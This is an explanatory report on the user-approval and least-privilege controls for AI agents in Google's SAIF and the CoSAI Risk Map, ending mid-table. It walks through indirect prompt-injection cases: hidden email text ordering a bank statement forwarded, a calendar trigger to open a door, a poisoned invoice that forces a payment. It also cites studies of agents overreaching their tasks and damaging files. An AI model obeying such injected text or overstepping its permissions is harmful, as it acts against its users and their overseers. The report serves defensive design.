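# User approval and least-privilege permissions for AI agents in Google's Secure AI Framework and the CoSAI Risk Map

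## What the two controls say and why Google and CoSAI adopted them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out using tools, which are outside programs or services it can call, such as an email account, a database or a payment system. A chatbot can write a tenant's letter to the landlord, but an agent with access to the tenant's mailbox can also send it.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is public guidance on securing AI systems. It centres on a map of AI risks and the controls, or protective measures, that developers can use against them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, maintains a similar catalogue called the CoSAI Risk Map, which started from SAIF's data. Both maps include two controls for agents. Agent User Control has a person approve certain actions before the agent takes them. Agent Permissions restricts the agent's tools, data and actions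 by least privilege, the long-standing security rule that a person or program gets only the access required for its task.

### How an agent comes to do the wrong thing

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) divides an agent's run into stages. The agent first takes in the user's typed or spoken request and contextual data, such as recent documents or the state of an application. It combines these with its system instructions, the developer's standing text on what the agent is for and what it may do, and sends everything to the model as one structured prompt. The model reasons about the user's goal and plans how to achieve it. To carry out a step, it issues a tool call, such as "send email" with the address and body filled in, which other software executes. The result can feed back into the next round of planning. When the loop ends, the application formats the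 output and displays it to the user.

The weak point is that single prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and a message from a stranger contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to find the latest bank statement and forward it to a given address. The agent has to read the message to summarise it, so the line enters the prompt as text alongside the user's request. If the model treats the line as an instruction, it adds a file search and an outgoing email to its plan, and the agent performs both through the user's own account. The mail server accepts the email because the account holder is allowed to send mail. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker never logs in, but the model carries out the attacker's commands "using the user's authority", as Díaz and colleagues put it.

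An injected instruction can take effect later. Google's *Focus on Agents*, the part of SAIF's website on agents, describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that tells the agent to open the front door whenever the user later says some unrelated word. Many agents also keep a memory between conversations, and an injected instruction saved there as a fact can affect tasks unrelated to the document it came from.

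SAIF calls an unintended action by an agent a rogue action, and the definition covers mistakes as well as attacks. In Google's standard example of a mistake, a user asks the agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends private information to someone who should not have it. A confirmation screen showing the full address might have prevented this, but a filter for malicious text would not have, because there was no malicious text. An agent can also misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident.

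Sensitive data disclosure, the other risk that SAIF stresses for agents, is the release of private or confidential data through a model or agent. It often overlaps with rogue actions, as in the email to the wrong Mike. An agent can also leak data less visibly, by putting a secret in the address of a web page it opens or by sharing more than the task requires, such as the user's health history when booking a restaurant table.

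### The wording of the controls

Under Agent User Control in *Controls*, the SAIF list of protective measures, Google directs developers to "ensure user approval for any actions performed by agents/plugins" if those actions "alter user data or act on the user's behalf". ("Plugin" is an older term for an add-on that connects a model to an outside service.) Taken literally, this covers nearly everything an agent does, even a web search, because the agent does it on the user's behalf. In its May 2025 paper, Google calls for explicit confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions.

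The Agent Permissions control sets least privilege as "the upper bound" on what an agent may do, and aims to minimise both the tools it can reach and the actions it can take with them. Within that bound, the agent's use of its privileges should be "contextual and dynamic", adapting to the user's query and to "trusted contextual information". The information must be trusted because an attacker could otherwise widen the agent's permissions by sending it an email. The same rule applies to personal data, so an agent filling out a form should share only what is appropriate for that form. To enforce this, Google suggests reference monitors, which are components that sit between a program and a resource and check each access.

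SAIF makes Model Consumers responsible for both controls. Google's *Risks*, the companion list of threats, defines Model Consumers as those who use AI models to build products and applications. For an email assistant, the Model Consumer is the company that builds it, not the person whose email it handles. That person gives or refuses approval, but the company has to build the approval step. SAIF assigns neither control to Model Creators, who train or develop the models. This fits the design, since a developer can put an approval step or a permission limit around a model without retraining it.

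Google maps Agent User Control to rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. It maps Agent Permissions to both risks and to insecure integrated components, which are vulnerable plugins, libraries or applications connected to a model.

SAIF's pages are inconsistent about which controls address sensitive data disclosure. The list of controls maps both agent controls to that risk, but the list of risks includes only privacy-enhancing technologies, user data management and output validation. The most likely explanation is that the list of risks is older. Its entry on this risk describes disclosure through querying "the model", and the list still uses the names "agent/plugin permissions" and "agent/plugin user control". Google's page on agents has a fuller definition, which covers querying "the model or agent" and discusses access to email, files and whole computers, and its mappings match the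 list of controls. That version is the better guide because an agent that can read a mailbox and open a web address can leak data that was never in the model's training set.

### Why neither control answers prompt injection itself

SAIF does not list either control against prompt injection, which seems odd at first because much of the danger starts with injected instructions. For that risk, it lists input validation and sanitization (screening what reaches the model), adversarial training and testing (making the model robust to hostile prompts) and output validation and sanitization (screening what leaves the model). The CoSAI Risk Map, as worded in June 2026, links the same three controls to prompt injection, without including Agent User Control or Agent Permissions. Both frameworks also have general measures, such as red teaming, that apply to every risk.

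The omission follows from SAIF's definition of prompt injection as causing a model to execute commands injected into its prompt. Neither an approval step nor a permission limit changes whether the model follows those commands. Both take effect afterward, when the agent tries to act. In the bank statement example, an input filter might strip out the white text, and a well-trained model might ignore it. If both fail, an agent with no permission to write to outside addresses still cannot forward the statement, and a user who sees a request to email a stranger can refuse it.

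Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, an interactive tour of the framework, likewise recommends filtering and training against prompt injection. Against rogue actions, it recommends output handling and minimal permissions, and adds that human involvement "may be necessary". An organisation that adopts only the two agent controls should therefore expect its model to follow injected instructions about as often as before, though it can hope to reduce the damage from each successful attack.

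### Google's reasons

Díaz and colleagues begin their case for the controls in the May 2025 paper by arguing that the potential impact of a rogue action scales directly with the agent's authorised capabilities and tool access. An agent that can only read a calendar can give a wrong answer or reveal an appointment. One that can also make purchases, delete files or adjust a medical device can do far more harm with the same planning error. The main argument for Agent Permissions is that developers can decide what a model is connected to, but have only partial influence over how often it errs.

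Current language models, they write, do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, in particular instructions from untrustworthy outside material. Developers can mark the boundary with delimiters or role tags, and training can teach a model to respect the marks, but nothing in the architecture enforces them. Iterative planning makes this worse because each pass through the loop can bring in new outside text and compound an earlier mistake.

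Google combines a policy engine, which is software outside the model that checks each proposed action and enforces hard limits, with model-based defences, such as training the model to spot attacks. According to the paper, each approach is strong where the other fails. Conventional software rules are predictable and testable, but they lack context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending a colleague a summary the user asked for, or it may be sending the document to an attacker, and a simple static rule struggles to tell the two apart. A model that judges the situation may see the difference, but new kinds of attack can still fool it, and its failures are hard to predict, which makes it a poor basis for guarding against irreversible actions.

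The paper argues from how agents are built. It reports no attack success rates and no trials of users facing approval prompts, so it supports having both kinds of defence but does not show how well either performs.

This reasoning leads to three principles, each with its own control. Agents must have well-defined human controllers (Agent User Control), their powers must be limited (Agent Permissions), and their actions and planning must be observable (Agent Observability).

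The first principle requires the system not only to ask for confirmation but also to reliably distinguish an authorised user's instructions from every other input. Where a team shares an agent, one member should not be able to accidentally trigger actions that affect another. The principle of limited powers goes beyond least privilege as administrators usually practise it, because permissions should depend on the current request. A general-purpose agent should not be able to delete files while helping with creative writing, even if it may do so in another task. Users must also be able to inspect and revoke any authority they have given the agent.

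Agent Observability requires logs of the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning, and SAIF maps it to the same two risks as Agent User Control. It also supports the other two controls. Díaz and colleagues want developers to label each available action as read-only or state-changing, and to record whether it handles sensitive data. Without such labels, software cannot reliably identify the actions that "alter user data" and ask the user to approve them.

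### From SAIF to the CoSAI Risk Map

SAIF is older than its agent controls. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reported the launch on 8 June 2023. The framework then had six broad elements, such as extending existing security foundations to AI and automating defences. None covered user approval of an agent's actions. In its announcement, Google already compared prompt injection with SQL injection (an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command) and proposed similar remedies, such as sanitising inputs. The risk map came on 24 October 2024, when *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced a new SAIF website with an interactive map and a questionnaire that generates a checklist of risks and mitigations.

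OASIS Open (2024), the standards consortium that hosts CoSAI, announced the coalition on 18 July 2024, with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as founding premier sponsors. The paper on agents followed in May 2025. On 16 September 2025, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced the donation that made Google's map the starting point for a shared one. On 6 October, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, presented SAIF 2.0, which added a risk map for agents and restated the three principles.

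CoSAI adopted the two controls as part of a larger set of data. In a June 2026 copy of its repository, CoSAI explains why it wanted the map. It argues that the industry lacked a common vocabulary (people called the same attack prompt injection, instruction hijacking or prompt hacking) and that too much attention to the model had obscured risks elsewhere in the system. The second reason fits the two controls, which work outside the model. CoSAI has since expanded the map well beyond its source.

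| | SAIF | CoSAI Risk Map, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Two: Model Creators and Model Consumers | Eight, including agentic platform providers, application developers and end users |
| Components | Four areas (data, infrastructure, model, application), plus a separate diagram for agents | 23 components in one map, including an agent's reasoning core, tools and memory |
| Risks | 15 | At least 36 |

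Most of that growth is recent. In October 2025 CoSAI split a single "Agent/Plugins" box into its detailed agent components, and on 5 November CoSAI (2025) still listed the 15 risks of SAIF. The later additions include unregistered agents and agents stuck in endless loops of tool calls. CoSAI also runs automated checks that its risks and controls refer to each other consistently, which might have caught SAIF's inconsistency over sensitive data disclosure. The checks do not catch every error in the repository, where the introduction gives the number of roles as seven but the table of controls uses eight.

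The finer division of roles changes who is responsible for the two controls. CoSAI assigns Agent Permissions to agentic platform providers, who supply the software that agents run on, and to application developers. It assigns Agent User Control to both groups and to end users. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which defines all eight roles, gives platform providers the primary responsibility for safety controls on tool execution and application developers a supporting one. Its list of user responsibilities includes following usage policies, limiting the data they enter and reporting problems, but not reviewing an agent's proposed actions, which Agent User Control depends on users to do.

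In June 2026, CoSAI's text for Agent User Control was still Google's sentence, word for word, and the control was linked to the same two risks. CoSAI had expanded Agent Permissions, adding a delegation rule that an agent acting for a caller must check the caller's authority. It had also linked that control to three more risks: tools of doubtful origin, login credentials that cross from one customer's systems to another's, and the confused deputy. In a confused deputy attack, someone without access gets a program that has broad access to use it for them. CoSAI's data files still identify the two controls by older names, `controlAgentPluginUserControl` and `controlAgentPluginPermissions`, which date from when the map had one box for agents and plugins together.

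## User approval of agent actions

Agent User Control takes effect after an agent decides to act and before it does so. In the design Díaz and colleagues describe, the policy engine intercepts each tool call, for example "purchase item" with the shop, product and price filled in. Because the engine runs outside the model, an injected instruction can change the model's plan without changing the engine's rules.

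The engine checks each call against rules that developers wrote in advance. A rule can depend on the action's risk (whether it is irreversible or involves money), the current context, or earlier steps, such as whether the agent recently read untrusted material. The engine then allows the call, blocks it, or asks the user to confirm it.

Google's example is a spending rule that requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500 and blocks anything above $500. Under this rule, an agent buying office supplies can order $60 of printer paper without a prompt. If it picks a $250 chair, the engine holds the order until the user confirms it. If it tries to buy a $900 laptop, the engine blocks the purchase without giving the user the option to approve it. This is inconvenient for a user who wants the laptop, because they have to buy it some other way or get the limit changed, but it also means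 nobody can trick them into approving the agent's purchase.

This rule applies to each purchase separately, so ten orders of $60 would all go through. A developer could add a running total, since the engine can take earlier actions into account. Google's other example does depend on earlier actions, because an agent that has just processed data from a known suspicious source cannot send email externally unless the user explicitly approves.

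### What makes an approval valid

An approval protects the user only if the right person gives it and the action that runs is the one they approved. Díaz and colleagues call for secure input channels. For approvals, this means that they must come from a known controlling user through a channel that outside content cannot reach, such as a button in the application. If an agent accepted the words "approved, go ahead" from an email thread, anyone who could write to the thread could approve its actions. When a team shares an agent, the application also has to know which member clicked and whether that member may authorise the action. When an agent works overnight, there may be nobody to respond, so the developer has to decide whether the action waits or fails.

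The request must also show the actual action and its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the contents of a request affect reviewers' decisions. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke a restriction the user had set. Some violations were visible in the call, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Others depended on earlier steps. For example, sending a file to an approved recipient looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file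 from data the user wanted kept private. Each of four groups saw a different kind of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
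| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that arranging it better also helps is weaker. After adjustment, the last two groups differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the best request, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, in a test where half the actions were unsafe and they had good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the displayed facts from a trusted recorder instead of the agent's account, and checking again if the details of the call change after the user has reviewed it.

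Approval can fail in another way too, when an agent misleads the person who gives it or infers consent that nobody gave.

### Which actions need approval

The control's text, read literally, requires user approval for almost every agent action, but Díaz and colleagues reserve confirmation for critical or irreversible ones, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments and changing security settings.

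Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security practitioners, accepts either a human in the loop, where the agent waits for a person's decision, or a human on the loop, where the agent keeps working while a person watches and can step in. Its mitigation advice is stricter and gives the user "the final word" before a state-changing or irreversible action with high consequences. A person who is only watching a fast agent may not be able to step in before it completes such an action.

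CoSAI (2025) rejects universal approval in its July principles for agentic systems, stating that "the goal is not to have humans approve every action". It wants organisations to forbid some actions, set risk-based thresholds for human review and reserve direct intervention for "high-risk or anomalous events". This is hard to reconcile with the broad sentence that CoSAI took from Google and kept in its own Risk Map. A developer who wants to follow both has to interpret that sentence narrowly.

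The choice of threshold makes a large difference to the user's workload. Take an imagined working day, purely as an illustration, in which an office assistant performs 40 actions:

- 20 searches and readings of emails, files and web pages
- 10 small, reversible changes, such as draft emails and calendar entries
- 6 routine emails to colleagues
- 1 email that sends a confidential file to a new outside contact
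- 2 purchases, of $60 and $250
- 1 permanent deletion of 400 old files

| Threshold | Actions that need approval | Requests in the illustrative day |
|---|---|---|
| Control text, taken literally | All of them | 40 |
| Control text, limited to actions that change or send something | All except searches and readings | 20 |
| Díaz and colleagues, counting every sent email as irreversible | The deletion, the $250 purchase and seven emails | 9 |
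| Díaz and colleagues, limited to their own examples | The deletion and the $250 purchase | 2 |
| Google's self-assessment, human in the loop | The deletion, the $250 purchase and the confidential file | 3 |
| Google's self-assessment, human on the loop | None in advance | 0 |
| CoSAI's principles, if the organisation treats the same three as high-risk | The deletion, the $250 purchase and the confidential file | 3 |

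People spent 33 seconds on the most effective version in Hossain and colleagues' study. At that rate, 40 requests would take about 22 minutes and three would take less than two. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 production systems analysed include user approval during a run, and notes that one coding task can set off dozens of prompts.

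### A leak that looks like reading

In the web-address leak that Google describes, the site's owner receives the private information as soon as the agent requests the page. Whether that request would need the user's approval depends on where the threshold is set.

Read literally, the control text would require the user to approve opening a page whose address contains private data, as one of the 40 requests in the illustrative day. The narrower thresholds would probably miss this disclosure, because a system that sorts actions by type will class opening a page as reading. Díaz and colleagues point out that such disclosures are often irreversible, but the type of action doesn't reveal that. A policy engine could do better by using the agent's history, for instance by asking for approval whenever an agent that has read private files requests an unfamiliar address. The user would still have to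 notice the private data inside what may be a long string of characters.

Some coding agents base the approval decision on where data can go. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, that enforces limits on files and network access. The sandbox asks the user to confirm each newly requested web domain. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access turned off, according to *Agent approvals & security*. For preventing data leaks, the destination is a better test than whether the action changes anything, but it does not help once a domain is approved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a case in which files left a user's workspace through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of permitted destinations.

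### How people answer approval requests

Users of coding agents approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic at one point put the approval rate in Claude Code at roughly 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These rates alone do not prove carelessness because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though their reasons may have nothing to do with safety.

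To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

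The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the study to support a product change. The drop within sessions is more informative than the overall rate, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The company advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

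People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about an Anthropic usage study. Anthropic says experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more. It interprets this as a move from checking each step to supervising the whole run, which resembles oversight with a human on the loop. The Decoder describes the increase in interventions as small, so they probably do not make up for the lost checks.

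Many users switch approval prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did.

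People describe their own habits more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, but a request that leaks data through a web address would look like read-only access.

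*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in reviews of code written by agents. Among 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly, approvals rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this change could reflect better code, and rejecting code is a different decision from stopping an action that is about to run.

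### Would fewer requests help?

CoSAI uses the term "control fatigue" for the loss of attention, and warns that relying too heavily on human intervention produces "security theater rather than robust controls". The usual response is to require approval only for a few high-consequence actions. CoSAI's principles recommend this, as does OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes a policy of letting low-risk everyday actions run without friction and stopping higher-risk ones for review.

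Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write to its workspace without asking, while network access is off by default. The 84% figure does not measure whether users read the remaining prompts any more carefully.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that sending users fewer approval requests helps them catch overreach. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The second group spent more time on each request than the first (about 12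 seconds compared with 8) but approved more of the overreaching actions (46.1% compared with 40.3%).

A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests to 10.9, but participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve everything.

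Yan's simulated day involved only about two minutes of decisions, which is too short to produce much fatigue, and participants risked none of their own money or data. Some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of those asked about every action allowed. The study therefore cannot rule out a benefit from fewer requests over months of use. It does show that people can approve many unwanted actions even when they get few requests and have time to consider them.

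Anthropic's test also found that testers who met the dangerous command early in a session, before fatigue had much chance to build up, caught it only about 17% of the time. The rate later fell to 5%. If fatigue explains that fall, fewer prompts might prevent it, but they would not improve the poor rate at the start. Better requests might, but the most effective version in Hossain and colleagues' study took twice as long to answer as the conventional prompt, so it is practical only if the agent asks rarely.

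Rarely asking users for approval also makes safety depend more on the rules that decide when to ask. If the policy engine classes a harmful action as routine, as it easily could when the agent fetches a web address, the user sees no request, and the only remaining protection is whatever limits the developer has set on the data and destinations the agent can reach.

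## Least-privilege permissions for agents

Agent Permissions sets a fixed limit on the tools and actions available to an agent, narrows that set for the current request, minimizes data disclosure, and limits the authority the agent borrows from someone else.

The upper limit on an agent's permissions applies whatever the user asks. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a research agent, which should not be able to modify financial accounts. A developer can enforce this by never connecting the agent to the bank, or by giving it a read-only bank credential. The agent must also be unable to edit its own permissions, because it could then raise the limit.

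Within its maximum permissions, an agent should get only those the current request needs. For example, an assistant helping with a short story might open a web page for research that contains an instruction to delete the user's documents. The assistant would have no deletion tool to call, because writing the story doesn't require one.

Data needs a separate limit because an agent can misuse information it was allowed to read. SAIF suggests using reference monitors to enforce this limit. The term comes from operating-system security, where a reference monitor must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering and simple enough to verify. Suppose an agent is filling in a parcel-delivery form, and the user's profile contains an address, a phone number and a passport number. A monitor between the agent and the profile releases only the address and phone number. Hidden text on the page may instruct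 the model to enter the passport number, but the model can't do so because it never received the number. Someone still has to decide which fields each form needs.

### Delegated authority and the confused deputy

A personnel agent might have access to every salary in a company because it prepares the payroll. If a clerk asks it what the manager earns, the database checks the agent's credential, finds it valid and returns a figure the clerk could not have looked up directly. This is the confused deputy problem, and it can occur without prompt injection when an agent relies on its own permissions while acting for someone else.

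CoSAI's delegation rule guards against this by limiting the agent, at each handover, to the actions that both it and its caller may perform. If U is the set of actions open to the user and A the set open to the agent, the agent may perform only the actions in U ∩ A. If it passes the job to a second agent with permissions B, that agent may perform only those in U ∩ A ∩ B.

Suppose a clerk asks an office assistant to deal with a bill, and the assistant hands the job to a payments agent:

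| Action | Clerk (U) | Assistant (A) | After first handover (U ∩ A) | Payments agent (B) | After second handover (U ∩ A ∩ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read salaries | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Make a payment | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The payments agent has its own permission to make payments, but not on this clerk's behalf. If it had checked only its own permissions, the clerk could have obtained a payment by asking the assistant.

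This works only if the payments agent can identify the clerk as the source of the request. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026) calls for credentials that identify both the user and the agent, and for every system along the chain to check them. It also recommends limiting the number of handovers. In its announcement of the paper, CoSAI (2026) says that cancelling one delegation automatically cancels all those that follow from it. The paper says only that this "should" happen, whereas it says that delegated authority "must not" expand.

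The intersection rule does not help when the user has the authority that an attacker wants. An instruction hidden in the user's email runs with the user's full rights. The rule also does not stop agents from combining their powers, which CoSAI lists as a separate threat. One agent might copy customer records into a shared note and another might publish the note, while each stays within its permissions.

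### Three payments through the invoice agent

CoSAI applies these limits to an agent that reads invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and due date, checks purchase orders and proposes payments. The agent can also make small payments itself, within strict limits.

The agent has its own rights to read invoices and purchase orders, along with restricted access to the payment system. It gets further rights from the person it works for. When an accounts-payable analyst logs in, the agent receives an "on-behalf-of" token, a credential that identifies both the analyst and the agent and lists what the analyst has delegated, such as viewing invoices and proposing payments for certain cost centres. The logs can then record who made a request and which agent acted on it, which a shared account would obscure.

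Delegation tokens should last seconds to minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. A short lifetime does not prevent prompt injection, because the agent carries out the injected instruction while its token is still valid.

The paper's sample rule allows a payment only if five conditions hold. The table applies the rule to three imagined payments, assuming the analyst's token covers both proposing and making payments.

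| Condition | Normal payment | Injected payment to an unknown supplier | Injected payment that meets every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has the invoice-agent role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User has the accounts-payable analyst role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount is at most 5,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 | 4,900 |
| Supplier is on the approved list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk score is below 70 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
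| Result | Paid | Refused | Paid |

Suppose hidden text in an invoice causes an agent to attempt a payment to a company the business has never dealt with. The payment system rejects it because the company is not on the approved list. This protection works only if the agent cannot edit the list. In one of CoSAI's failure scenarios, an attacker manipulates an invoice agent with broad write access into altering supplier records and then starting fraudulent payments.

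The 4,900 payment goes to a real supplier that is owed only 1,900. An attacker who took over the supplier's email account sent an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to pay the larger sum. The payment meets every condition and is too small to trigger the extra approval that the paper requires for higher-value payments. The attack uses only the permission to pay approved suppliers, which the agent needs to do its job.

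The company could require the amount to match an open purchase order, provided the payment system checks this itself instead of trusting the model. That would stop this payment, but not every abuse of a power the task requires. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Progent* that their own permission system has the same gap. Their example is a seller whose text persuades an agent to favour the seller's product over other valid options.

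In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested how well fixed limits contain a model that follows injected instructions. Five small models read hostile text in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Hagverdiyev recorded the action each model chose, then submitted the same request with a broad credential and with credentials limited to the task.

Harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the limited credentials. The system still accepted every request the task permitted when credentials were limited. Typical requests took about 2 milliseconds with either a broad or a simple limited credential, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate policy program decided whether to allow them.

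The zero follows almost by definition, because the study counts an action as harmful only if it falls outside the task's permissions, and the limited credentials block exactly those actions. The more useful finding is that these checks can be fast and need not obstruct legitimate requests. Hagverdiyev supplied the permissions for each task, so the study doesn't show where the right permissions would come from.

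### Why task-dependent permissions are hard

Nobody can write permissions by hand for every request a general assistant might receive. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential board paper and send the summary to Priya, a colleague. A fixed rule would either block this email or also allow one to a stranger. A better rule would allow email only to Priya, but nobody can write it before seeing the request. Even that rule would not determine how much of the paper the summary should include.

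In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) found the same problem in a small test of 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed none of them under a fixed rule against changing anything, because every task required some change. Under a fixed rule that banned only deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, but the rule did not stop inappropriate actions such as forwarding sensitive email.

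A model could instead write the permission rules for each request. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, finds Google's idea of task-dependent permissions intriguing but doubts that it can work well. The only implementation Willison can think of uses more AI to adjust the permissions, and prompt injection could influence that AI too.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google’s approach to AI Agents* mocks the principle that agent powers must have limitations as obvious ("Really? Thank you so much!"), but concedes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, seems to lack it. The post argues that without strong built-in authorisation, developers will design their own, and many will do it badly. It also asks Google to say more clearly who is responsible for what.

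CoSAI's identity paper partly answers the point about MCP by saying that MCP servers should validate an agent's credentials, check each request against policy and pass on only restricted credentials. The paper does not change the protocol, so developers still have to build these checks. CoSAI's framework for dividing responsibilities answers the other complaint more directly.

### Three ways to protect the rules

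Willison's objection applies if the model setting the permissions is exposed to the attacker's text. Tsai and Bagdasarian, both at Google, designed Conseca to avoid that exposure. A separate model writes the rules from the user's request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It has no access to the contents of emails or files. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca banned deletion and allowed the agent to send mail only from the user's account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line.

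On the same 20 tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no restrictions. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. The test used one planted message and a prototype, so it doesn't establish a general attack success rate. Writing the rules can add seconds to each task.

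Conseca is weak at handling requests such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email". The rule-writing model cannot determine which permissions the agent needs because it is not allowed to read the email.

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, lets the rules change as the agent learns more. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and can propose new ones after each tool call. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old and new rules. If the new rules don't allow anything the old ones blocked, Progent applies them automatically, but otherwise the change needs approval.

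Suppose Alice emails the user, asking them to post a summary of recent messages on Slack. The agent needs approval for new permissions to read those messages and post there. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict posting to that account without asking for approval. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may propose permission to send email, but the solver will flag this as an expansion of permissions.

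Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks containing planted injections. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The share of ordinary tasks completed changed little on either. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions.

The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing. The low rates therefore mainly reflect how well the model wrote the rules, rather than the solver's value. With careful manual review, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but real users are often less careful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to relax the rules. When a person approves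 the expansions, they are the last defence against this.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced another approach, called CaMeL. A model that sees only trusted input writes the plan as a short program. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before every tool call. In the board-paper example, CaMeL could distinguish an address that the user supplied from one that appeared in the paper. This is more precise than allowing or blocking all email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible message where email is permitted.

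### What later tests found

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested these two systems and three others on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They offered each system thousands of possible tool calls, some necessary for the task and others not, and recorded which it would allow. Their measure of excess privilege is the share of unnecessary calls allowed, with more weight on harmful ones. These results use Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to write the rules or judge the calls:

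| System | Excess privilege | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
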